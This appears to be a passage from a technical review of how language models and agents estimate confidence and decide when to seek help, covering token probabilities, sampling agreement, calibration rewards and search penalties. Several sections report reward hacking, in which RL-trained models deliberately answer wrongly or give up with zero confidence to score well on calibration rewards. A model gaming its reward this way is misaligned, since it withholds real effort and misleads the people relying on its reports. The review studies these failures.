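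| Basic Python problems | Small model alone | 0.719 | 0 | 1,183 tokens |
| | Full reasoning, then deferral | 0.779 | 79% | 1,206 tokens |
| | Short reasoning, then deferral | 0.714 | 35% | 422 tokens |
| | Large model alone | 0.810 | all | not given |

On ALFWorld, the agent matched GPT-5.2 for a little over a third of the price. But calling the large model at random steps already raised success by 0.087, and choosing the steps by perplexity added another 0.038. Roughly 70% of the improvement therefore came from access to a better model, and the rest from knowing when to use it. That 0.038 is not much larger than the statistical noise in the two figures, although perplexity beat random deferral in every pairing of models that Piatrashyn and colleagues tried. In MiniGrid, a simple grid maze, deferral by perplexity raised success from 0.855 to 0.950, while GPT-5.2 alone reached 0.990.

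The modest gain is consistent with the quality of the signal. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark 2,411 of the small model's steps as helpful or not, and the action's perplexity separated the helpful steps from the rest with an AUROC of 0.684. In ALFWorld, most of the calls also came late in a run, when the small model was already in trouble, which isn't necessarily when help is most useful.

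Farzaneh and Simeone's results are mixed. On grade-school maths, short reasoning did better than full reasoning, but it also deferred three times as many problems to the large model, which would raise success by itself. Their comparison with a plain cap on reasoning is more informative. At the same deferral threshold, stopping after 80 tokens gave a success rate of 0.933 with 16% of problems deferred, while their classifier gave 0.913 with 22% deferred, though it used only 17 tokens. The improvement in the signal seems to come from cutting the reasoning short, while the classifier mainly saves tokens. On the Python problems, their method used about a third of the reasoning but did no better than the small model alone, even with a third of the problems deferred.

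A better signal could raise accuracy considerably. Of 1,300 maths problems, 147 (11%) were solved only by the large model. An agent that deferred exactly those problems to the large model would score 95.8%, compared with about 90% for the large model alone.

### Wording and meaning

The probability of an answer depends on how the model phrases it as well as on whether it is true. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the model is nearly certain of the fact but undecided about the phrasing, each phrasing gets only a share of the probability.

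The usual substitute is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. Suppose ten samples contain the three phrasings above four, three and two times, and "Lyon" once. The most common phrasing has a share of 0.4, but the three phrasings of Paris together have 0.9. Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to the groups' shares, which gives 0.33 here, compared with 1.28 if each phrasing counts as a different answer. Sampling agreement needs only the text of the answers, so it works when a provider doesn't return token probabilities, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

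It is less settled whether sampling agreement is well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They found that it was reliably well calibrated for base models (those with pretraining only) that answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so after instruction tuning or when the model reasoned step by step first. They argue that a model can adjust the probability of an answer such as "Paris" only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer, which it often can't do when a long calculation comes first.

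Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, report the opposite for reasoning. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions from instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Of the four methods they tested, only sampling agreement was well calibrated, and P(True) was among the three that failed. The disagreement may come partly from how calibration was measured. One of their measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even if every confidence value is too high, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. In that case, sampling agreement would be useful for ranking answers on reasoning tasks, but its confidence values would still need correcting.

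Sampling also takes much more compute, since ten samples need about ten times as much as one, and an agent would have to sample at every step. It doesn't always help, either. An ALFWorld agent must pick its action from a list of exact commands, so there is no wording to vary, and semantic entropy separated good steps from bad ones slightly less well there than perplexity did (AUROC 0.665 against 0.684). This suggests that making the model choose from a list, as KnowNo also does, could deal with varied wording using less compute than sampling.

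An agent that hands steps to a larger model needs only the small model's token probabilities, so it can still defer when the larger model's probabilities are hidden. Piatrashyn and colleagues note that providers expose token probabilities for most models of the size used in their work. But if the main agent runs on a closed model that returns only text, its designers have to rely on sampling or stated confidence.

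### What reasoning and later training do to the signal

Most current agents reason before they act, which can make the final probability uninformative. Once the reasoning concludes that the answer is B, the model will write B with a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Farzaneh and Simeone describe how a small model that keeps reasoning after settling on a poor action becomes more confident in it, and so doesn't call for help. Using the probabilities of the reasoning text instead doesn't solve the problem. When Piatrashyn and colleagues tried this, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.684 to 0.616.

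The effect differs between models. Müller and colleagues had reasoning models answer multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of the final letter. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, and their probabilities became concentrated on it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options as they reasoned, and their probabilities stayed spread out and were about as well calibrated as the base models' or better. Müller and colleagues suspect differences in training but couldn't check, because the training details aren't public. Farzaneh and Simeone saw overconfidence in a small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, so the task probably matters too.

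Instruction tuning has a similar effect even when the model does no reasoning. In most model families Müller and colleagues tested, the instruction-tuned versions put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. ECE can miss this, as it did with model A in the earlier example.

The chat format may be partly to blame. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite its finding that such models are much more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. If so, some of the apparent loss of calibration may come from how the model is asked rather than from a change in the model itself.

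Some miscalibration is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RL on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated until they raised the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 2.5, which turns a split of 0.90 to 0.10 into 0.71 to 0.29, largely fixed calibration on three different tests. But changing the temperature mostly makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and does little to change how the answers rank. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier RL might do damage that a temperature change couldn't undo, and models now get far more RL than theirs did.

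### Thresholds on new data

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* that the best threshold for token confidence varied a lot between datasets, so they needed questions from the same dataset to find a good one. P(IK) had the same problem when trained on trivia. KnowNo and Farzaneh and Simeone's method make this reliance on similar data an explicit assumption, which is more transparent but doesn't remove the problem.

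I think this objection is weak for an agent that does one type of job, or at least easy to address with a few hours of labelling every so often. A clinic's booking assistant, for example, sees much the same requests every week. The objection is serious for a general agent, because it needs help most on unfamiliar tasks, for which nobody has calibration data.

### Token confidence against stated confidence

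Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities matched whether a model's answer was right more often than the model's own statement of how sure it was. They asked models factual questions from Google searches and had them add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. Llama 2's labels matched whether it was right 45% of the time, against 73% for token confidence with a tuned threshold. But Llama 2 got only 30% of the questions right, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have scored 70%. The comparison is more convincing for ChatGPT, where stated confidence scored 53%, token confidence scored 67%, and labelling every answer "uncertain" would have scored 58%.

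Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that such comparisons can depend on the prompt under which the token probability is read, a detail that many papers don't report. The prompt matters because the probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 settings in total, and had each model give its answers along with a stated confidence. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probability.

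Token confidence read after the bare question had an average AUROC of 0.568, far below the 0.702 of stated confidence. Token confidence read after the prompt that had produced the answer averaged 0.757, higher than stated confidence. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only statistically clear cases. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. When the models chose from lettered options instead, the better signal by AUROC never changed, which is another point in favour of KnowNo's format.

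The evidence that stated confidence is better than token probabilities may partly reflect token probabilities read under the wrong prompt. Kim and Kang recommend reading them under the prompt that produced the answer if the model is deciding whether to give that answer. They tested mainly models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on short answers without reasoning, so their recommendation may not hold for a large agent that thinks at length before each action.

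Their results also make the threshold problem worse. Average token confidence in the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so a threshold set under one prompt is useless under the other. An agent's prompt grows with every command it runs and every file it reads, so its designers have to calibrate on whole runs, as Farzaneh and Simeone do, and probably have to recalibrate whenever they rewrite the instructions.

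## The case for training models to state their confidence

Some researchers prefer to have the model write out its confidence, as in "I'm 70% sure", and train it until the number is accurate. Stated confidence needs only the model's text and avoids the problem of varied wording. However, models usually state numbers that are far too high. Advocates reply that ordinary training never penalises a model for stating the wrong number, and that a suitable loss or reward can.

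### GPT-3 learns to give percentages

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems. They sorted the problems into types, for instance by number of digits, and used GPT-3's accuracy on each type as the target confidence for all its answers to that type. If GPT-3 solved 61% of a type, it learned to write "61%" after each of those answers, right or wrong. They acknowledge that some targets will be poor. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low one because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications.

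They then tested GPT-3 on two new kinds of problem. One kind had several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. On these, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the token probabilities of the answers (0.374) and a constant guess (0.341). The other kind was mostly multiplication and division. There, stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than a constant guess (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104). GPT-3's training carried over to new problems, but not reliably. The model was underconfident on the first kind, which it found much easier than the training problems, and it seems to have written only percentages that had appeared in its training examples.

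Lin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning because it was easier to run through OpenAI's interface, though they thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would have been more principled.

### Copying a number or being scored on it

SFT treats "61%" as text to reproduce. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to that exact text, so a model that puts the rest of its probability on "60%" gets the same loss as one that puts it on "5%". Someone also has to work out the 61% figure before training.

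A model may not learn to express uncertainty if its targets are simply the outcomes, with "100%" after every right answer and "0%" after every wrong one. Suppose a model gets 70% of some questions right and can't tell which ones. If it copies these targets faithfully, it will write "100%" seven times in ten and "0%" the other three, at random, and never "70%", the only useful confidence it could state.

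Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, keep the outcomes but change the loss. Once the model has answered, they read the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 100 as its stated confidence. For each number they take the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome, then average the gaps, weighted by the probabilities. They call this the tokenized Brier score. If the answer is wrong and the model puts 0.8 on "90" and 0.2 on "20", the loss is

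0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.656.

Moving probability from "90" to "20" lowers the loss, and moving it to "5" lowers it further, so the loss reflects how far off each number is. In the earlier example, writing "100%" and "0%" at random has an average loss of 0.42, compared with 0.21 for always writing "70%". Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest its true chance of being right. The method needs only a grade for each answer, so nobody has to supply a confidence for the model to copy.

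Three models were trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that need information from more than one article, and tested on it and four other datasets. The table gives the expected calibration error.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other four, before | Other four, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
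| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The error on new datasets fell by nearly half for two of the models. Qwen improved much less, even on its training dataset, so a loss with the right minimum doesn't guarantee that training reaches that minimum.

### A reward for being right and knowing it

Developers usually train reasoning models with RL, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores stated confidence and, as Kalai and colleagues argue, encourages guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty from this reward. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its doubts and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong.

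If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model gets its highest average score, p², by stating its true chance of being right. With p = 0.7, the average score is 0.49 for stating 0.7, 0.40 for claiming certainty and 0.45 for stating 0.5. The score also rewards accuracy, because p² rises with p. If the model chooses between an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right and one with a 0.4 chance, the first scores 0.49 on average and the second 0.16, even if the model states its confidence honestly for both.

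RL also avoids labels that go out of date. The model makes new attempts throughout training and each gets its own grade, so the confidence it learns changes as its ability changes.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two runs. One used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of background. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The other run used 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They tested each model on the kind of question it was trained on and on five or six datasets of other kinds. The table also includes a second model of the same size, which learned to judge the answers of the model trained with the ordinary reward.

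| Training data | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other data | AUROC, other data | ECE, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before RL | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| | Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | Ordinary reward, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
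| Maths | Before RL | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| | Ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| | Ordinary reward, separate judge | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, RLCR greatly improved calibration and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Its discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was less impressive. On maths, the separate judge was clearly better at this. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the answer, with no extra training, had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. Those token probabilities were much too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but a designer who had graded HotpotQA answers could have corrected that. RLCR did better than the token probabilities on other data, where their AUROC fell to 0.60.

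An ECE of 0.21 on new datasets is still a large error for an agent that compares its confidence with a cut-off of 0.80. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the model can still be highly confident in several answers that contradict each other. Averages can also be misleading. The model trained with the ordinary reward stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, because its accuracy there happened to be about 90%.

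Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model skip this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained their own models with RLCR and found a larger loss of accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B lost about two points of maths accuracy compared with the ordinary reward, and a Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost more than seven, falling from 59.5% to 52.1%. On other kinds of question, the Qwen model's AUROC was only 0.54, barely better than chance.

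Their remedy is to also ask the model how confident it is in its reasoning. The model loses reward for a gap between its two confidences when the answer is right, and for having trusted its reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen and a little over half for Llama. It also lowered ECE on other questions from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen and from 0.28 to 0.19 for Llama. Under the extra penalties, however, the model earns more reward by stating slightly less than p, so part of the gain may come from a general push towards caution. Qwen's AUROC on other questions stayed at 0.54, which is consistent with this.

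### Numbers the model never tries

RL can reinforce only what a model does, so a model that almost never says "30%" has few chances to learn when "30%" would be right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before any RL, three recent open models stated confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers, including their wrong answers. They also proved that the size of RL's update to any confidence level is at most proportional to how often the model already states it.

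This happened when Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR. Its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise, because the model was mostly shifting between a few high confidence values until their average matched its success rate. On a harder maths test its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their method, CalibSFT, returns to copying, but only to prepare the model for RL. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With a success rate of 0.7, right answers get 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35, which still average 0.7 over the samples. Since 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, they train on equal numbers of answers for each target value, so that the model practices stating all of them. For wrong answers, they train only the stated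 confidence, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate bad reasoning.

The table gives averages over eight maths benchmarks, which resemble the training data, and eight benchmarks of other kinds.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
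| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |

CalibSFT alone did nearly as well as RLCR on maths confidence, but on non-maths questions it left the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than it was before the training. Its ECE on those questions fell mostly because the model became less confident overall. Adding RLCR raised the AUROC on those questions from 0.61 to 0.71, and the combination beat either method alone on confidence. Combining CalibSFT with each of four other RL methods also beat either method alone on non-maths questions. On maths, each combination beat its RL method alone, but CalibSFT alone was at least as well calibrated as three of the four combinations. These results are good evidence that scoring teaches the model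 something copying doesn't, and that scoring works better when copying comes first.

### When wrong answers pay

The Brier penalty alone would be a bad reward. A model that answers nonsense and states a confidence of 0 is always wrong and therefore perfectly calibrated, so it receives no penalty. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions, and its accuracy fell to zero. The bonus for a right answer is meant to prevent this, but it must be large enough relative to the penalty.

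The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to the bonus can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. The reward would be 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. A model that honestly states 10% gets −1.30 if it is right and −0.11 if it is wrong. If it instead writes nonsense and states 0, it gets 0, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average whenever its chance p of being right is below about 0.65.

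A bigger bonus doesn't remove the problem. The logarithmic penalty for a right answer grows without limit as q approaches 0, so it exceeds any bonus when confidence is low enough. The squared gap is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough to offset it.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options, then could either predict the next draw or enter an invalid answer. When trained with the logarithmic reward, it learned to enter the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. When trained with RLCR, it was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, a model trained with the logarithmic reward behaved normally and got 59.5% right, so at that point the danger looked mostly theoretical.

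Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026) that it also happens on practical datasets. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA from which they randomly removed some of the background text.

| Reward | When a deliberate error pays | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
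| Right answers, Brier penalty (RLCR) | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, double Brier penalty | p below 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers, logarithmic penalty | p below about 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | p below 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Tan and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This would hurt an agent with a helper less than a student in an exam, because a confidence of 0 would send the question to the helper. But the agent would also hand over questions it had a fair chance of solving, and training can't improve answers that the model has stopped attempting.

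Whether a model will game a reward is hard to predict from the reward alone. On one difficult set of maths problems, both the double penalty and the logarithmic one reduced accuracy to almost zero. On an easier set, the double penalty did almost no harm. A developer who tested such a reward on only one dataset could easily conclude that it was safe.

Tan and colleagues prove which rewards are safe in theory. Such a reward must meet three conditions. First, stating the true probability must be the best policy. Second, stating more confidence must never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one. Third, when stated confidence is almost zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets the third condition, since both answers earn 0. Shrinking the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its size worked as well in practice, because a deliberate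 error then earns more than a real attempt only when the chance of being right is below one or two in a hundred.

Tan and colleagues designed a range of rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence, and the trained models mostly leaned as intended. Choosing the direction could be useful for an agent whose unaided failures do much more harm than its needless questions. But a safe reward can still train a model badly. One of the new rewards, which meets all the conditions, gave an accuracy of 33% on the easy part of the difficult maths set, compared with 53% for the ordinary reward. Of all the new rewards, it also leaned most towards underconfidence.

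### Agents that search and run code

All these models answered from what they already knew or what was in the prompt. An agent also gets information from its tools, which could make its confidence better or worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, ACL 2026) found that the effect depends on the tool.

One experiment compared Qwen2.5-3B with no tool, with a prompt telling it to use one, and after RL had trained it to use one. For a fair comparison, it included only questions that all three versions got wrong. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.88 with no tool to 0.95 after RL with web search. On HotpotQA, it rose from 0.86 to 0.97. With a code interpreter, it fell from 0.97 to between 0.87 and 0.89 on three sets of maths problems.

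Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, which is a clear sign that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, and the agent becomes more confident in its answer because it has searched. This explanation is plausible, but the study used search only for factual questions and code only for maths, so the difference could partly come from the tasks. Code made the agent less overconfident, but it was still very poorly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.87 in its wrong answers.

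They then trained three search agents to state their confidence, using several rewards. The smallest agent's results are typical of the trade-off. Its training data included Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, but not SimpleQA Verified.

| Reward | Accuracy, Natural Questions | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, SimpleQA Verified | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 34.8% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
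| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.94 | 0.09 | 21.2% | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| RLCR with a third of the penalty | 44.5% | 0.68 | 0.31 | 35.8% | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Margin reward | 45.5% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 36.6% | 0.76 | 0.19 |

RLCR's confidence looks excellent, but the agent got only about half as many of the Natural Questions right. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. When an agent gives up on a question and states a confidence of 0, that answer is easy to distinguish from a right one, which improves both the AUROC and the ECE. Reporting calibration without accuracy would therefore make the worst agent in the table look like the best.

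This is consistent with the proof that deliberate errors never increase the expected reward under RLCR, because at low confidence they reduce it very little. At a stated confidence q, the reward for a right answer is exactly 2q higher than for a wrong one, so at 5% the difference is only 0.10. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under ordinary RL and 0.0075 under RLCR. These gains may be too small to keep a search agent trying when it faces many hard questions and needs several good searches to answer one.

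The margin reward fixes this by giving every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, with the confidence terms added. If those terms have equal weight, stating the true probability is still best. All three agents maintained their accuracy, and the larger two were also much better calibrated on SimpleQA Verified, with ECEs of 0.15 and 0.11. The improvement persisted when a commercial web search service replaced the stored copy of Wikipedia. For the agent with a code interpreter, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on a standard set of maths problems, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on competition problems from 2024.

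RL therefore corrected much of the overconfidence that search causes, but little of the overconfidence on problems far beyond the agent's ability. Xuan and colleagues used models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and questions with short answers. They leave open how well the method would work on long reports or plans, where what counts as correct is less clear and feedback comes later.

### Every method needs a grader

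The advocates concede that a model can't learn to state its chance of success without feedback on whether it has succeeded. Lin and colleagues needed graded answers to compute their targets, and ConfTuner, CalibSFT and all the RL rewards need a grade for every training answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), which argues that putting confidence into words has its own drawbacks, still starts with a program that checks each attempt against a reference answer.

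The model also learns the grader's mistakes. If its answers are right 90% of the time and the grader's only mistake is to reject one right answer in ten, the confidence that earns the most reward is 0.81. Tan and colleagues list this among the limits of their work. Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers so that a program could grade them almost perfectly. An agent that fixes bugs would learn to state its chance of passing the tests, which may be higher than its chance of having fixed the bug.

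When a task has no grader, agreement among a model's repeated answers can partly substitute for one. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains a confidence estimate on this agreement. Agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but the paper states that it is not a probability of being correct. Pres and colleagues, three of whom also developed RLCR, want to train models for consistency much more widely, but would also keep a reward tied to the truth, because a model that always writes the same nonsense is perfectly consistent.

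## The case for learning when to seek help from rewards

Some researchers use RL to train an agent's decisions directly, without asking it to state its confidence. The agent receives a reward when it succeeds and a penalty for any help it uses. With the earlier helper, the policy with the highest average reward asks for help exactly when p is below 0.80, even though nobody has measured p and the model never states it. Proponents argue that the model has to learn its own limits to score well. Nobody has to label what the model can do, and the rewards reflect its current ability as it changes, as they do when RL trains stated confidence.

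The same reward can also teach a model how to ask. In *Learning to Ask*, Kim, Li and Lee (2026) let small models consult a stronger model without training them to do so. The small models often did worse on the questions where they asked for help than when they worked alone. Many of their requests left out information the stronger model needed, which a better confidence threshold wouldn't fix.

### A charge for each search

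Gul and colleagues tested the idea with a search engine as the helper. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on Natural Questions, whose questions need one fact, and on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several. The reward was 0 for a wrong answer and up to 1 for a right one, with a deduction for searching.

Their RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The deduction for each right answer depends on how its number of searches compares with the fewest used by any right answer in its group. If the fewest is zero, a right answer that used one search earns 0.90 under their mildest deduction and 0 under their harshest. If the fewest is one, a right answer that used one search earns the full 1.

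RL can reinforce only behavior the model produces, so Gul and colleagues first fine-tuned it on demonstrations for 1,000 questions, each with a randomly chosen number of searches. About a third of the demonstrations ended in a wrong answer, and none contained information about the model's knowledge. Without this fine-tuning, the model stopped searching altogether on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA under the largest search penalty. The table shows the results with fine-tuning.

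| Training | Natural Questions: accuracy | Searches | HotpotQA: accuracy | Searches | 2WikiMultiHopQA: accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search engine | 26.0% | 0 | 26.5% | 0 | 9.2% | 0 |
| Free searches | 57.3% | 1.00 | 56.3% | 3.00 | 45.4% | 2.98 |
| Mildest charge | 59.8% | 1.00 | 55.4% | 1.14 | 46.0% | 1.60 |
| Harshest charge | 56.4% | 0.64 | 53.3% | 1.10 | 46.2% | 1.64 |

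On Natural Questions, the mildest search penalty had no effect, and the model searched once for nearly every question. Under the harshest penalty, it answered 36% of the questions from memory and got 57% of those right, about the same as on the questions it searched for. A model that had to answer every question from memory got only 26% right, so this model was good at choosing which questions to answer without searching.

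### Reading a search as "I don't know"

Gul and colleagues then took the search engine away and counted any attempt to search as an abstention. They compared these abstentions with those of models trained specifically to abstain, whose training needed capability labels. One of these models was trained with SFT and another with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses with one marked as better.

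| Model | Natural Questions: right, of all | Right, of those answered | HotpotQA: right, of all | Right, of those answered | 2WikiMultiHopQA: right, of all | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH, harshest charge | 20.9% | 57.4% | 17.3% | 59.9% | 4.6% | 32.5% |
| SFT on labels | 21.7% | 43.3% | 20.7% | 34.2% | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| DPO on labels | 22.3% | 56.2% | 19.9% | 53.1% | 3.3% | 31.6% |

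MASH was much more reliable than the SFT model when it answered, and about as good overall as DPO, without any labels. But it declined more questions than it needed to. On HotpotQA, it declined 91% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and 31% of those that the original model always got right, compared with 86% and 12% for DPO.

A search means that help raises the expected reward even after the penalty for searching, which isn't quite an admission of ignorance either. Suppose a model has a 0.10 chance of answering an obscure question from memory and a 0.15 chance after searching, and a search halves the reward. Searching then earns 0.075 on average, compared with 0.10 for answering from memory, so the model should answer from memory even though it will usually be wrong. Such cases seem to have been uncommon here, probably because Wikipedia covers most of the questions.

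Setting a reward for abstention directly worked much worse. When Gul and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model abstained on everything within 25 training steps.

### Helpers who share a reward

Eisenstein and colleagues create the incentive through a conversation, in a method they call collaborative self-play. Three copies of Gemma2-9b, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, work on a factual question. One copy, which has no tools, receives the question and asks the other two. One of these helpers can search Wikipedia and the other can search PubMed, a database of medical research. Each helper decides whether to search, then either states its answer plainly or marks it as a hedge. The asker chooses the final answer. The group earns a reward based on the quality of that answer, with a small penalty for each search and no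 direct reward or penalty for hedging.

A simplified game shows why this should work. Each helper either searches and answers plainly, or guesses and hedges. The asker prefers a plain answer to a hedged one and otherwise picks at random. Suppose that on a medical question, the PubMed helper is right with probability 0.8 after searching and the Wikipedia helper with probability 0.3, while either is right with probability 0.25 when guessing. Each helper gets 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 if it searched. Each cell lists the PubMed helper's average reward, then the Wikipedia helper's.

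| | Wikipedia helper searches | Wikipedia helper guesses |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed helper searches | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.70, 0.80 |
| PubMed helper guesses | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The PubMed helper does better by searching, whatever the other helper does. The Wikipedia helper always does better by guessing, because searching lowers its reward by 0.1 and adds only 0.05 to its accuracy, and its plain answer would also compete with a better one. So only the better-equipped helper searches. If the Wikipedia helper stated its guess plainly instead of hedging, the asker would have to pick between the two answers at random, and the group would be right 52.5% of the time instead of 80%. In the actual training, every search lowers the group's reward, but the best combination is the same.

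This works only if the helpers' tools differ enough. If the Wikipedia helper were right with probability 0.7 after searching, the game would have a second stable outcome, in which the Wikipedia helper searches and the PubMed helper guesses.

Eisenstein and colleagues sampled 32 conversations per question, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and fine-tuned the model on the best conversation that used that sequence. Averaging the reward across conversations with the same sequence makes training less likely to reinforce a lucky guess. After three rounds of training, they tested the model with one search tool and nobody to ask.

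They compared it with the original model, given only a prompt explaining the actions, and with a model trained by direct supervision. To train the supervised model, they sampled the model's solo attempts and taught it to answer plainly if its best plain answer was good enough and to hedge otherwise. The table gives the results with the Wikipedia tool. F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Training included questions from BioASQ and PopQA but not from the other two datasets.

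| Test questions | Prompted: F1 | Searches | Self-play: F1 | Searches | Supervised: F1 | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (medicine) | 0.423 | 97.2% | 0.538 | 18.2% | 0.542 | 13.6% |
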